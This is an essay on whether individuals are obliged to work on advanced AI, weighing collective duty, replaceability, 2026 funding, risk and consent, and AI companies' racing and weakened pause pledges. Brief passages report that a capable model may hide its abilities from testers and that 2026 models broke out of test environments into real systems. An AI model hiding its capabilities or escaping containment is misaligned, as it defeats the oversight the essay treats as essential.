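Even if building a well-intentioned advanced AI is a priority for humanity, it doesn't follow that a particular person has a duty to work on it, just as an orchestra's need for an oboist doesn't mean that the violinist should take up the oboe. An argument for such a duty has to show that humanity's obligation passes to that person, that they would do more good in AI than elsewhere given what other people are doing, and that nobody nearly as good would otherwise do the work. The duty must also respect whatever limits there are on personal sacrifice.

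### How a group's obligation reaches its members

A collective obligation is a group's obligation to do something that no member could do alone. A jury, for instance, has to reach a verdict, which no single juror can do. Juries have rules for making decisions, but humanity has none, so some philosophers doubt that it can have obligations at all. Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even a random collection of strangers can be to blame for failing to organise themselves when one of them needs help. If she was right, people's most pressing duty about advanced AI may be to create a body to make decisions about it. For most people, that would mean voting and campaigning rather than engineering.

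Suppose the 100 adults in a village have a week to build a flood bank, which takes 400 hours of work. They would finish it if each of them worked four hours, but half of them do nothing.

In his 2000 book *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, Liam Murphy treated helping others as a shared project in which nobody has to sacrifice more than she would if everyone did their part. On this view, the 50 willing villagers owe four hours each, or 200 hours in total, which is enough to build only half the flood bank. Murphy limits how much they must give, but they can still choose how best to use those hours. If moving a family and its animals to higher ground takes ten hours, they could move 20 families instead of building a bank that won't hold.

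Singer's position implies that the willing villagers must do whatever the others leave undone. In 1972 he considered the argument that if everyone in his position gave £5, the refugees from East Bengal would have enough, so he had no obligation to give more. He objected that £5 each would be enough if everyone gave, but most people don't. On his view, the 50 villagers owe eight hours each. If 90 villagers did nothing, the other ten would owe 40 hours each, unless that meant sacrificing something comparable to what the flood would destroy.

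Margaret Gilbert derives members' duties from their joint commitments. In her best-known example, two people are out for a walk together. If one strides ahead without a word, the other is entitled to rebuke him, because they are jointly committed to walking together. People enter a joint commitment by openly expressing their readiness to do something as a body, and on her account none of them can cancel it alone. If the villagers agreed to build the bank, each of them owes the others her part, and the 50 at work can demand that the absentees turn up. Whether the 50 must also do the absentees' share depends on whether the villagers agreed to work four hours each or to get the bank built. Someone who never agreed doesn't have this duty, though she may have other reasons to help.

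Singer's answer seems right for the flood bank. Four extra hours is a small sacrifice to save a village, and if the arrangement is unfair, the willing villagers have a complaint against their idle neighbours, not against the children who would drown. Murphy's view has the same trouble when two adults see two children drowning and one adult walks away, because it implies that the other has done her fair share once she has pulled out one child. The second child's parents are unlikely to accept Murphy's reply, which was roughly that our horror if she leaves their child is a reaction to her coldness and doesn't show that she has broken a duty.

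But Murphy's view is more appealing when the work is enormous and hardly anyone is doing it. Suppose that building a good AI would take 100,000 people ten years. At 2,000 hours a year, that is two billion hours, or 24 minutes for each of the five billion people of working age. On Murphy's view, the violinist owes the project a sacrifice equal to 24 minutes' work, which she could make by contributing a little to someone else's salary. On Singer's view, she may owe it her career, because hardly anyone else will contribute their 24 minutes. It is hard to believe that other people's inaction could increase her duty so much. Murphy's limit applies only to sacrifice, though, so it wouldn't excuse an engineer who would enjoy working on the project and be well paid for it.

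Gilbert's account doesn't apply to the violinist. Humanity has never committed itself to building a good AI, and nobody has asked most people whether they want one. The account does apply to people who have joined a project together, although the young Yudkowsky resisted even that. He wrote in 2000 that if every other Singularitarian died in a "tragic trucking accident", the last one would carry on alone, and that an organisation can have no real moral force. Suppose Alice gives Bob a million dollars for his plan, and Bob hires Carol to write the AI. Yudkowsky thought that none of them would owe the others gratitude or obedience, since each would be using the others to pursue their own goal. His view explains why Carol would keep working if the other two gave up. But she would surely wrong Bob if she left without warning the week before a safety test that only she could run.

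### What one more person adds

Even if the violinist owes other people a great deal of help, her help might do more good elsewhere. Most large projects have diminishing returns, because early workers take the most valuable jobs. Suppose the nth person to join a project adds 1/n units of good. The 100th person then adds 0.01 units, and the 1,000th adds 0.001.

Now suppose that AI safety is five times as important as preventing pandemics, so each contribution to it counts five times as much. If about 1,000 people work on AI safety and 100 on pandemics, one more person adds about 0.005 units (5/1,000) by working on AI safety, or 0.01 units (1/100) by working on pandemics. She does twice as much good by working on pandemics, even though AI safety is more important.

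In general, she should choose the project with the higher ratio of importance to workers. If everybody did this, people would stop switching once AI safety had five times as many workers as pandemic prevention. The more important project should therefore get more people, but not all of them. But the 1/n rule doesn't fit every project. Half a flood bank may be useless, so the last few hours of work may add nearly all the value. Research is probably closer to 1/n, because one person can discover something alone, though a laboratory with nobody to run its computers is more like the flood bank.

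Her contribution also depends on replaceability, or how much of the work someone else would do if she didn't. If she would produce 100 units a year in a job and the next candidate would produce 90, she adds only 10 by taking it. Derek Parfit illustrated the point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Four people can save 100 trapped miners by standing on a platform that raises a lift. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people alone, in which case a fifth person would take your place on the platform. You should save the ten, because the miners will survive either way, even though your share of the 100 would be 25. Yudkowsky's Singularitarians would have to agree, because he wanted each of them to count the others' success as her own.

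Subtracting 90 from 100 leaves out what the losing candidate would do instead. Suppose she would do 100 units of good in the job and he would do 90, but he would do 60 in another job and she would do 30 by giving benefit concerts. They produce 160 units between them if she takes the job and 120 if she doesn't, so taking it adds 40. If there is also a 30 percent chance that the employer would fail to fill the post without her, her expected contribution to the job itself rises from 10 units to 37 (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10). Nobody can estimate these numbers precisely. An interviewer could hardly distinguish a candidate who is 90 percent as good as her from one who is 95 percent as good, but the difference halves what she adds to the job itself when the post is sure to be filled.

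Parfit also warned against ignoring contributions because they are small. He imagined 10,000 wounded, thirsty men in a desert, and 10,000 other people who each have a pint of water. If these people pour their pints into a cart that divides the water among all the men, no single pint noticeably relieves anybody's thirst, but together the pints relieve everyone's. Someone who keeps her pint can't excuse herself by saying it would have made no difference.

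Something similar is true of reducing the risk from AI. Suppose 10,000 people work on safety, and together they cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. In expectation, that saves 8 million of the people now alive, an average of 800 per worker. Under the 1/n rule, the last person to join saves about 82. At $5,000 per life, matching that would take a $410,000 donation to malaria charities. If somebody 90 percent as good would otherwise have filled her place, she adds about 8 lives, which a $41,000 donation would match. Parfit was right that a tiny part of a huge effect can be well worth having. But a recruiter who quoted the average of 800 would exaggerate the last worker's contribution about tenfold, or about a hundredfold if someone nearly as good would have taken the job.

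People with rare skills have a better reply, since the next candidate for their work may be 20 percent as good, or may not exist. Tsimerman, the Fields medallist who moved into AI safety, is probably hard to replace. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, has announced $10 million for an institute he is establishing. But many more people think they are irreplaceable than are. One way to check is to ask how long the job stood empty before the person applied.

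### Where an extra person would add most in late 2026

Companies spend far more on building advanced AI than donors give to make it safe. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. It has also made agreements worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade for computing power, chips and data centres, some of them conditional. OpenAI planned to grow from roughly 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* (2026).

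By comparison, the 13 funders that Manifund lists expect to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in all of 2026, about a fifth of what Anthropic alone spent on computing in six months. Many of the figures are guesses, and the total counts some money twice, but it also leaves out what companies spend on their own safety research. About 1,100 people worked full time at AI safety organisations in 2025, slightly more than half of them on technical research. This is probably an undercount, since it misses many people in universities and in China. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the people working to make AI safe at the companies themselves might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

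If 1,100 people work on safety and 8,000 work at OpenAI, the 1/n rule implies that one more person contributes about seven times as much in safety as at OpenAI, provided the two kinds of work are equally important. The comparison is crude, because OpenAI's planned staff includes salespeople and some of its researchers work on safety. Still, other companies employ thousands more, and anyone who thinks AI is arriving too quickly would count an extra developer's contribution as negative. Someone who wants a well-intentioned AI will therefore usually contribute more by working on its intentions, or on oversight of the companies, than by making it more capable.

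It is less obvious whether she should give time or money. The funders on Manifund's list gave about $570 million in 2025 and are expected to give more than three times as much a year later. If the 1/n rule holds for dollars as it does for workers, the next dollar will then add less than a third of what it added in 2025. There are still few people deciding how to spend the money. The table shows the seven largest funders for which Manifund gives substantial figures, excluding one new fund with two staff.

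| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff | Expected 2026 giving per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | 75 | $13 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | 3 | $83 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | 18 | $11 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 11 | $9 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100 million | 12 | $8 million |
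| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | 10 | $6 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | 1 | $40 million |

Some of these people do administrative work, and the table leaves out the part-time advisers that the Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on. Together, the 13 funders have about one full-time staff member for every $13 million. If an additional grantmaker could improve the use of that much money by 5 percent, she would add as much as a donor who gave $650,000 a year.

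Much more money may be coming. TNW reported an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Giving away a tenth of that in a year would provide $37 billion, though only part would go to AI safety. The sum depends on the value of AI companies. According to the Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026), some investors' valuation of Anthropic fell from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week.

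Not everyone with good judgement should become a grantmaker, partly because there may be few jobs available. In the autumn of 2026, the OpenAI Foundation was recruiting for 15 jobs, but Coefficient, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis listed no open roles on their websites. A funder can be short of staff without being ready to hire, because experienced people have to train the new ones. Coefficient was, however, looking for founders. In September it launched Project Tailwind, which offers new AI safety organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Someone who can start and run an organisation may therefore be more useful than someone who can choose between existing ones.

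Junior researchers are much easier to replace. Fellowships in AI safety and related research were expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice as many people as worked in the whole field the year before. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, so the best person they reject is probably almost as good as the last one they admit. Organisations have more trouble finding heads of operations, security specialists, researchers who can manage others, and people who understand both the technology and government. A good hospital administrator might add more than a gifted mathematics graduate, since she could let an organisation hire several researchers it couldn't otherwise manage. Junior researchers are the only source of senior ones, but there are already a great many of them.

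The violinist's mathematics degree would put her in the most crowded part of the field. If she would add little by joining, she could go on playing without appealing to a prerogative. If she has also managed the orchestra's finances for ten years, she may be much harder to replace.

The alternatives to AI safety change too. Coefficient has said that by default it will give its stakes in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, to keep its AI policy funding independent of how those companies perform. According to Manifund, the charity has said that Coefficient expects to make hundreds of millions of dollars of these investments by the end of 2027, although nobody knows what the stakes will eventually be worth. If the money arrives, the next donation for malaria nets will also add less than it does now, and a donor who compared the two causes in 2025 should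 compare them again.

### When machines do the research

The next candidate for a research job is increasingly an AI. The Information reported in July 2026 that an OpenAI researcher considered the company's GPT-5.6 model better at AI research than most human interns. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month in the autumn. A year at that rate would multiply that spending by about 4,000, so the rate can't last, but a few more months would matter a good deal.

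Automation could make an extra person either much less useful or much more useful. If AI agents do the same work as people, they count as workers in the 1/n rule. Adding 9,900 agents to 1,100 people means that the next person adds 1/11,000 instead of 1/1,100, a tenth as much. But suppose that people and agents need each other, and that their joint output is

√(H × A),

where H is the amount of human work and A the amount of machine work. An extra unit of human work then adds ½ × √(A/H). If A grows a hundredfold while H stays the same, each extra person adds ten times as much as before.

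Someone whose job is to try out well-understood training methods is probably in the first position. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, AI agents did this kind of work for about $4 an hour. At that price, $40,000 buys 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work, so an engineer with a high salary might do more for this research by paying for it than by doing it. Someone who decides which faults the agents should look for, or whether to believe them when they report success, is closer to the second position. That could change if agents learn to do these things too.

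Faster research doesn't necessarily leave more time for safety. In its share prospectus, Anthropic warned that using AI in its own research might increase its models' capabilities faster than it could develop safety measures for them, the Arizona Daily Star reported. Suppose that, at today's pace, a dangerous system is ten years away. If automation makes capabilities research five times as fast, the system arrives in two years. If it makes safety research only three times as fast, researchers complete six years' worth of safety work by then instead of ten.

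Having two years instead of ten does the most harm to work that can't be sped up. That includes much of the work of passing laws, negotiating treaties and building trust between rivals, so an extra person may soon contribute more to these efforts than to research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has offered a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections in which leading AI companies help check one another's security before deploying new systems. An AI agent might draft the inspection rules in an afternoon, but someone still has to persuade competitors to let each other in.

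## Risk, consent and the right to undertake the project

An engineer may have to turn down a job building advanced AI even if she is very hard to replace and might do more good there than anywhere else. A violinist may not break her rival's wrist to win a seat in the orchestra, and most people think she may not do it to raise money for malaria nets either. Although building an advanced AI isn't an assault, it may expose everyone to a risk of death, and hardly anyone has consented to that risk.

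### What people may stake

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that modern technology called for a new moral rule. His essay *Technology and Responsibility* recalls a chorus in Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels at human cleverness. The Greeks believed that people could never exhaust the sea's fish or upset the balance of nature, but people now can. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, summarises his argument that people's power to change the world is growing while their power to foresee the results tends to shrink. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas concluded that nobody may ever gamble with the "existence or essence of man as a whole".

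Jonas accepted that almost any action gambles a little with other people's interests, and he allowed much larger gambles to avert a great evil. In his view, a statesman may stake his nation's existence on a war if the alternative is its destruction, but not to make a tolerable life better. His reason was that people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. He thought most grand technological ventures aim at improvement, so they don't justify such gambles.

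Bostrom rejects the comparison between developing superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, since someone who declines to play goes home in good health. He prefers to compare humanity to a heart patient who needs a dangerous operation.

The comparison depends on who the patient is. A cure for ageing would avert a great evil for each living person, but Jonas wanted to protect humanity, which isn't dying of old age because children replace their grandparents. Bostrom can treat the species as a heart patient only because his model leaves out later generations. Jonas needs a reason why there should be later generations at all. *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, a dissertation on his work, examines his attempt to prove that "humanity ought to be", which someone with a person-affecting view won't grant.

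Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence could protect people from other dangers fits Jonas's exception better. If those dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year, the chance over 200 years is about 18 percent. Building an AI that carried a 5 percent risk and afterwards removed the other dangers would make survival more likely than refusing to build it. If every option puts humanity at some risk, a rule against ever taking such a risk can't be sufficient. However, a danger spread over 200 years leaves plenty of time to make the AI safer first, which a statesman who expects an invasion in the morning doesn't have.

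### The taxi at the bridge

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with their two closest relatives when a canal bridge starts to lift. The driver, annoyed at the delay, asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so anyone sane would say no.

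Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release the model GPT-5. He thinks Altman had even more reason for restraint, because nobody could calculate the risk, eight billion lives were at stake instead of four, and Altman, unlike the driver, had not asked the people whose lives were at risk.

How bad a gamble is also depends on the possible gain. For someone with 40 years to live, a 1 percent chance of death means losing almost five months of life on average, about 42,000 times the five minutes saved. The jump would be worth it only if the risk were below about one in four million. But in Bostrom's simplest model, the break-even risk was 97 percent, because the prize was more than a thousand years of life. Häggström grants that GPT-5 might do much more good than saving five minutes. Even so, most single releases seem closer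 to the taxi than to the operation. A company that tests a model for another six months delays a useful product, but does not necessarily delay a cure for ageing.

Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them investigated and found this very unlikely, but their report ended by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable". The project went ahead with the test anyway. Häggström compares this to OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which concluded that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, and also called for more research. Neither the test nor GPT-4's release led to the feared disaster. But one safe explosion was better evidence about the next than one AI's good behaviour is about its successor's, because whether the atmosphere can ignite is a fixed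 fact, while each new AI is a different system.

#### How much risk is too much

Some risks are too small to worry about. Häggström points out that crossing a street might start a world war through some absurd chain of events, and he puts the chance above one in 10³⁰. The choice is already difficult when a product has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Such a product would kill 8,000 people on average, but he hesitates to forbid it on this ground alone, because philosophers still disagree about multiplying tiny chances by enormous losses.

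In 2023 Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction a person would accept for the sake of continued AI development. He put his own at 2 percent. According to Häggström, his reason was that many other things threaten humanity and AI might save us from them. This is a numerical version of Jonas's exception. Someone who put the extinction risk from other dangers at 6 percent and expected AI to remove a third of it should accept about a 2 percent risk from AI, since 0.98 × 0.96 is roughly 0.94. That is still a large concession, because 2 percent of eight billion people is 160 million. Häggström doesn't give his own Faust parameter, but he says it is far below the present risk, which he judges to be well into double digits.

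A bigger difficulty arises if companies apply the limit to one release at a time. If each release carries an independent risk p, then n releases carry a total risk of

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of 35 releases carried an independent 2 percent risk of human extinction, the total risk would be 1 − 0.98³⁵, or 50.7 percent. To keep the total at 2 percent, each release would have to carry a risk of less than about 0.06 percent, or one in 1,700. Similarly, if nine companies each accept a total risk of 2 percent, their combined risk is about 17 percent.

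The risks are probably not independent. Perhaps there is a 2 percent chance that the training method all the companies share produces a hostile AI. If so, 35 similar models could carry a total risk of little more than 2 percent, and each safe release would be some evidence that the next will be safe too. If instead no two models would both turn out hostile, the total could be as high as 70 percent. Aaronson's figure covers AI development as a whole, so this doesn't count against him. But a company that checks each model against a fixed limit, and ignores the other models, can't know what total risk it is helping to impose.

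Häggström thinks developers must show that the risk is small before they release anything, and he doubts that their present tests can show this. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and a clever enough model may hide what it can do. Testers also have to run a model before they know whether running it is safe. This last worry proved justified in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that models had broken out of their testing environments and into real computer systems, according to AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Both companies paused some tests while they added safeguards.

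### Asking eight billion people

A heart surgeon with an excellent record still needs her patient's consent, and the patient may refuse for a bad reason or for none. Häggström complains that Bostrom discusses the operation without mentioning consent. Launching a superintelligence would be like operating on eight billion people at once, with no way to exclude those who refused.

Giving everyone a veto would forbid nearly every large project, including railways. If one person in a million objected to building a superintelligence, 8,000 people would veto it. Yet Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's view that anything less than a veto shouldn't be called informed consent, because individuals would have no right to opt out. Häggström therefore gives up the medical standard of informed consent and asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign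 and voters understand the subject. He adds that a successful AI would still disrupt every part of the labour market, so people would deserve a say even if it couldn't kill them.

One objection is that a majority can't consent on behalf of a minority to being killed. If two of the three passengers in the taxi vote to jump the bridge, the third still has a complaint. But majorities often impose deadly risks on minorities. A country that builds a motorway knows that some people who voted against it will die on it. This seems acceptable because the risk to each person is small, nearly everyone gains from the road, and later voters can close it. No later vote can reverse extinction, so it is reasonable to ask for more than a bare majority, as many countries do to change their constitutions.

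Refusing the gamble also imposes a loss on people who didn't agree to it. An 80-year-old with cancer might gladly accept a 20 percent risk of immediate death for a cure. If the rest of the world votes to wait, she will die without the treatment she would have chosen. She has a real complaint, though a weaker one than a healthy 20-year-old who dies in a launch she opposed, at least if killing someone is worse than failing to save her, as most people believe. But a great many people are in the 80-year-old's position, and a fair vote would have to count them too.

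#### What the public has been asked

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable and strong public support. The statement shows only its signatories' views, so surveys are better evidence of public opinion.

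In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the speed was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said "too fast". Around eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, while slightly fewer than half thought the same about competing with China.

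In two earlier polls, people chose between care and speed. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reported that 77 percent of respondents in the 2025 Axios Harris poll wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, while 23 percent preferred fast progress despite mistakes. The wording favored care, since few people like mistakes. A Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 gave a stronger reason for speed. Respondents chose between a careful approach that manages potential risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten still chose care, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Respondents disagreed about who should oversee the technology, with 28 percent choosing the industry itself, 26 percent state governments and 24 percent Congress.

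However, wanting AI to develop more slowly is not the same as wanting to stop it. A CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in September 2026 found that very few wanted to stop AI completely. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most thought AI could lead to medical breakthroughs and that the United States had to develop it faster than China. Respondents also tended not to trust AI companies to manage it responsibly on their own.

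All these surveys covered only Americans, who make up about 4 percent of humanity, and none included a question about what risk of extinction people would accept in return for a cure for ageing. They do not show that the public consents to a dangerous launch, or that it would refuse every attempt to build a superintelligence. Americans seem willing to let AI development continue under control, but unhappy with its present speed. Data centres were an issue in major races before the November 2026 midterm elections, but a vote on where to put a data centre falls far short of the informed election that Häggström wants.

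#### A kind master

Paolo Benanti is a Franciscan monk and professor of moral philosophy who advises the Vatican on AI. In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, he asks for nearly the same two conditions as the October 2025 statement. He believes that wisdom and moral reasoning are qualities of the soul that no computation can produce, so he thinks people who handed their most important decisions to a machine would be submitting to a "lifeless authority". He wants AI to remain a tool, and he holds developers and governments responsible for whatever they build.

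One reader answered that nobody knows exactly what souls do, so the lack of one puts no known limit on what a machine might achieve. That is a good reply to anyone who expects AI to stay weak, but Benanti's conclusion doesn't depend on AI staying weak. If a soulless machine could become extremely capable, he would have more reason to insist on control.

Benanti's argument counts against a well-intentioned superintelligence as well as a hostile one. An AI that ran the world kindly, and better than people do, would still be a master. Public consent wouldn't make it permissible either, because he thinks people must resist the temptation to give up their agency. Jonas's rule, which protects the "essence" of humanity as well as its existence, may support the same conclusion. But people already give much authority to others, such as judges and central bankers, without losing their dignity. They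 can usually take it back, and a superintelligence would be much easier to accept if people could overrule it.

### The case for a careful builder

The companies building advanced AI have an answer to Häggström, which Anthropic has set out most fully. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its AI, grants that AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. It calls the company's decision to build AI anyway a "calculated bet", arguing that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front than to leave the field to those who care less. It also concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI quite differently.

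Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk from AI depends on how carefully people train and test the systems, so he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice". He also thinks one careful company can improve the others, which he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. He considers halting AI development infeasible and undesirable, since authoritarian states might build AI first and everyone would lose its benefits. He believes people can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

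Some figures show what this defence needs. Suppose that, without the careful company, a careless one will build the first superintelligence, with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. The careful company would halve the risk if it finished first, and has a 30 percent chance of doing so. If it joins the race, the total risk falls to

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20 = 17 percent.

But the careful company's entry may also hurry everyone else. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field. If the extra haste raises every company's risk by a fifth, the total becomes 20.4 percent, and the careful company has made things slightly worse. But if its example starts a race to the top, in which the careless companies cut their risk from 20 to 15 percent before the haste is added, the total is only 16.2 percent, and the argument for entering could still hold.

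The calculations also assume that no one launches a second superintelligence after the first. If the careless company launches its own anyway, the careful one has only added a second danger, and the total risk rises from 20 percent to 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28 percent. A careful builder therefore reduces the risk only by replacing or reforming the careless ones.

There is some evidence of reform. In a post about its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one in 2023. This is Anthropic's own account, but the dates make it plausible. There is less evidence that any company is careful enough. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to three companies, one each from the United States, China and Europe. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic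 Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic ranked first of nine with a C+, and no company got an A in any category. People exposed to the risk might prefer the best of these companies and still not want any of them to take it.

Häggström accepts that "someone else will do it" helps to explain why companies race, but denies that it excuses them. Each company can truthfully say that AI is coming regardless, but only because the others are building it, so together they are responsible for its coming. The commentator Liron Shapira, quoted in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), thinks that when a company known for safety builds AI, it makes building AI seem acceptable for anybody. Rob Miles, who was debating him, thought Anthropic was well placed to deal with the safety problem but agreed that it would be better if nobody were moving towards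 superintelligence.

The excuse that somebody worse would otherwise do it is sometimes valid. If a family is going to be driven home anyway and the only other driver is drunk, a sober person does nothing wrong by driving them. But it would be wrong to drive if a policeman was trying to close the road, or if the offer persuaded the family to leave a hotel where they could have stayed safely. The AI builders' defence therefore weakens as it becomes possible to stop the race to build advanced AI.

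### The promise to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy met part of this objection. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026.

The company's reason was a collective action problem. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In its post, Anthropic added that its tests often couldn't show whether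 a model had passed a danger threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might find it impossible to provide the strictest protections alone. It could have redefined those protections to make them easy to achieve, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

The Center for AI Safety criticised such changes in its *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, warning of a "vicious cycle" in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further. A promise to pause is also most useful when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it had ever needed to pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal defence of the change, Karnofsky replies that the company had always been free to revise the policy, and had said that it might do so if other developers didn't keep to similar commitments.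 This clears Anthropic of breaking its word, but it also suggests that the promise had been weaker than many people thought.

Suppose there are two companies. The risk is 20 percent if both race, 22 percent if only the careful one pauses, and 8 percent if both pause. A company that wanted only to reduce the risk would race if its rival raced and pause if its rival paused, so it would lose nothing by promising to pause whenever the rival did. A company that mainly wanted customers would prefer to race in either case. Häggström has this second kind in mind when he compares AI companies to players who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma. Both kinds race until someone offers to stop. Anthropic's new policy includes conditional commitments that apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the same recommendations. These commitments are worth more if someone other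 than Anthropic decides when that condition holds.

The dispute became public on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories declared that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They accused it of racing to be first to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported that at least 80 prominent people had signed by then. They included Nate Soares, who wants a ban on superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster progress. The physicist Max Tegmark, who also signed, said that Anthropic's leaders warned in public of human extinction but boasted to investors about self-improvement as a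 competitive advantage.

Twelve days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he considered six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company had also barred the use of each new frontier model to help develop its successors during the model's first 14 days, except in safety work. These steps count against the charge that the company's concern is only for show, but they don't restore the promise, because the company that chose the delay can also end it. In September, Amodei had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is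 at most an eighth of that time.

### When taking part is permissible

An engineer who wants to test models, secure them against theft or report on their faults can most easily justify taking the job. Her work can make everyone safer even if her employer ought not to be racing, much as a medic may treat soldiers in an unjust war. Shapira's complaint applies to her a little, since her reputation improves the company's, but she can reduce this problem by speaking frankly in public about what she finds.

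An engineer who makes the models more capable can justify her work only if every part of the careful builder's argument holds. Others would have to be going to build the technology anyway, her company would have to lower the total risk by more than its speed raises it, and the company would have to be willing to stop when stopping would help. These are factual claims that people who own the company's shares are badly placed to judge, so outsiders need to be able to check them. Amodei has proposed giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators.

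Karpf (2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the danger worse, but asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself. The builders must answer this even if their risk estimates are right, because a taxi driver who has calculated a risk correctly still has to ask his passengers before taking it. Amodei has since asked Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies use a new model to help build the next one. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that this plan makes the regulator a single point of failure and that large companies would end up writing the rules. He may be right to distrust regulators, but voters can replace a government that appoints bad ones, which they can't do with the head of a company.

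A company that says it must race because nobody has coordinated a slowdown can't then obstruct efforts to coordinate one. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. If the allegation is true, it damages the company's case for building AI at all more than a low safety grade does. A company may still oppose a badly drafted bill, as long as it supports one that would bind it.

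An engineer could help build advanced AI without wronging anyone if rules of this kind limited the total risk across companies and releases, and if the public had a real chance to reject them. A launch that might kill everyone would need much clearer consent than the surveys provide. Until then, her best defense of capability work is that it makes a race she can't stop less dangerous, and she has to give it up if that stops being true.

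Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic, warning that both were "gambling with our lives". AP reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Before joining such a company, an engineer would be wise to write down what would make her leave and give the list to a friend who owns no shares in the company.
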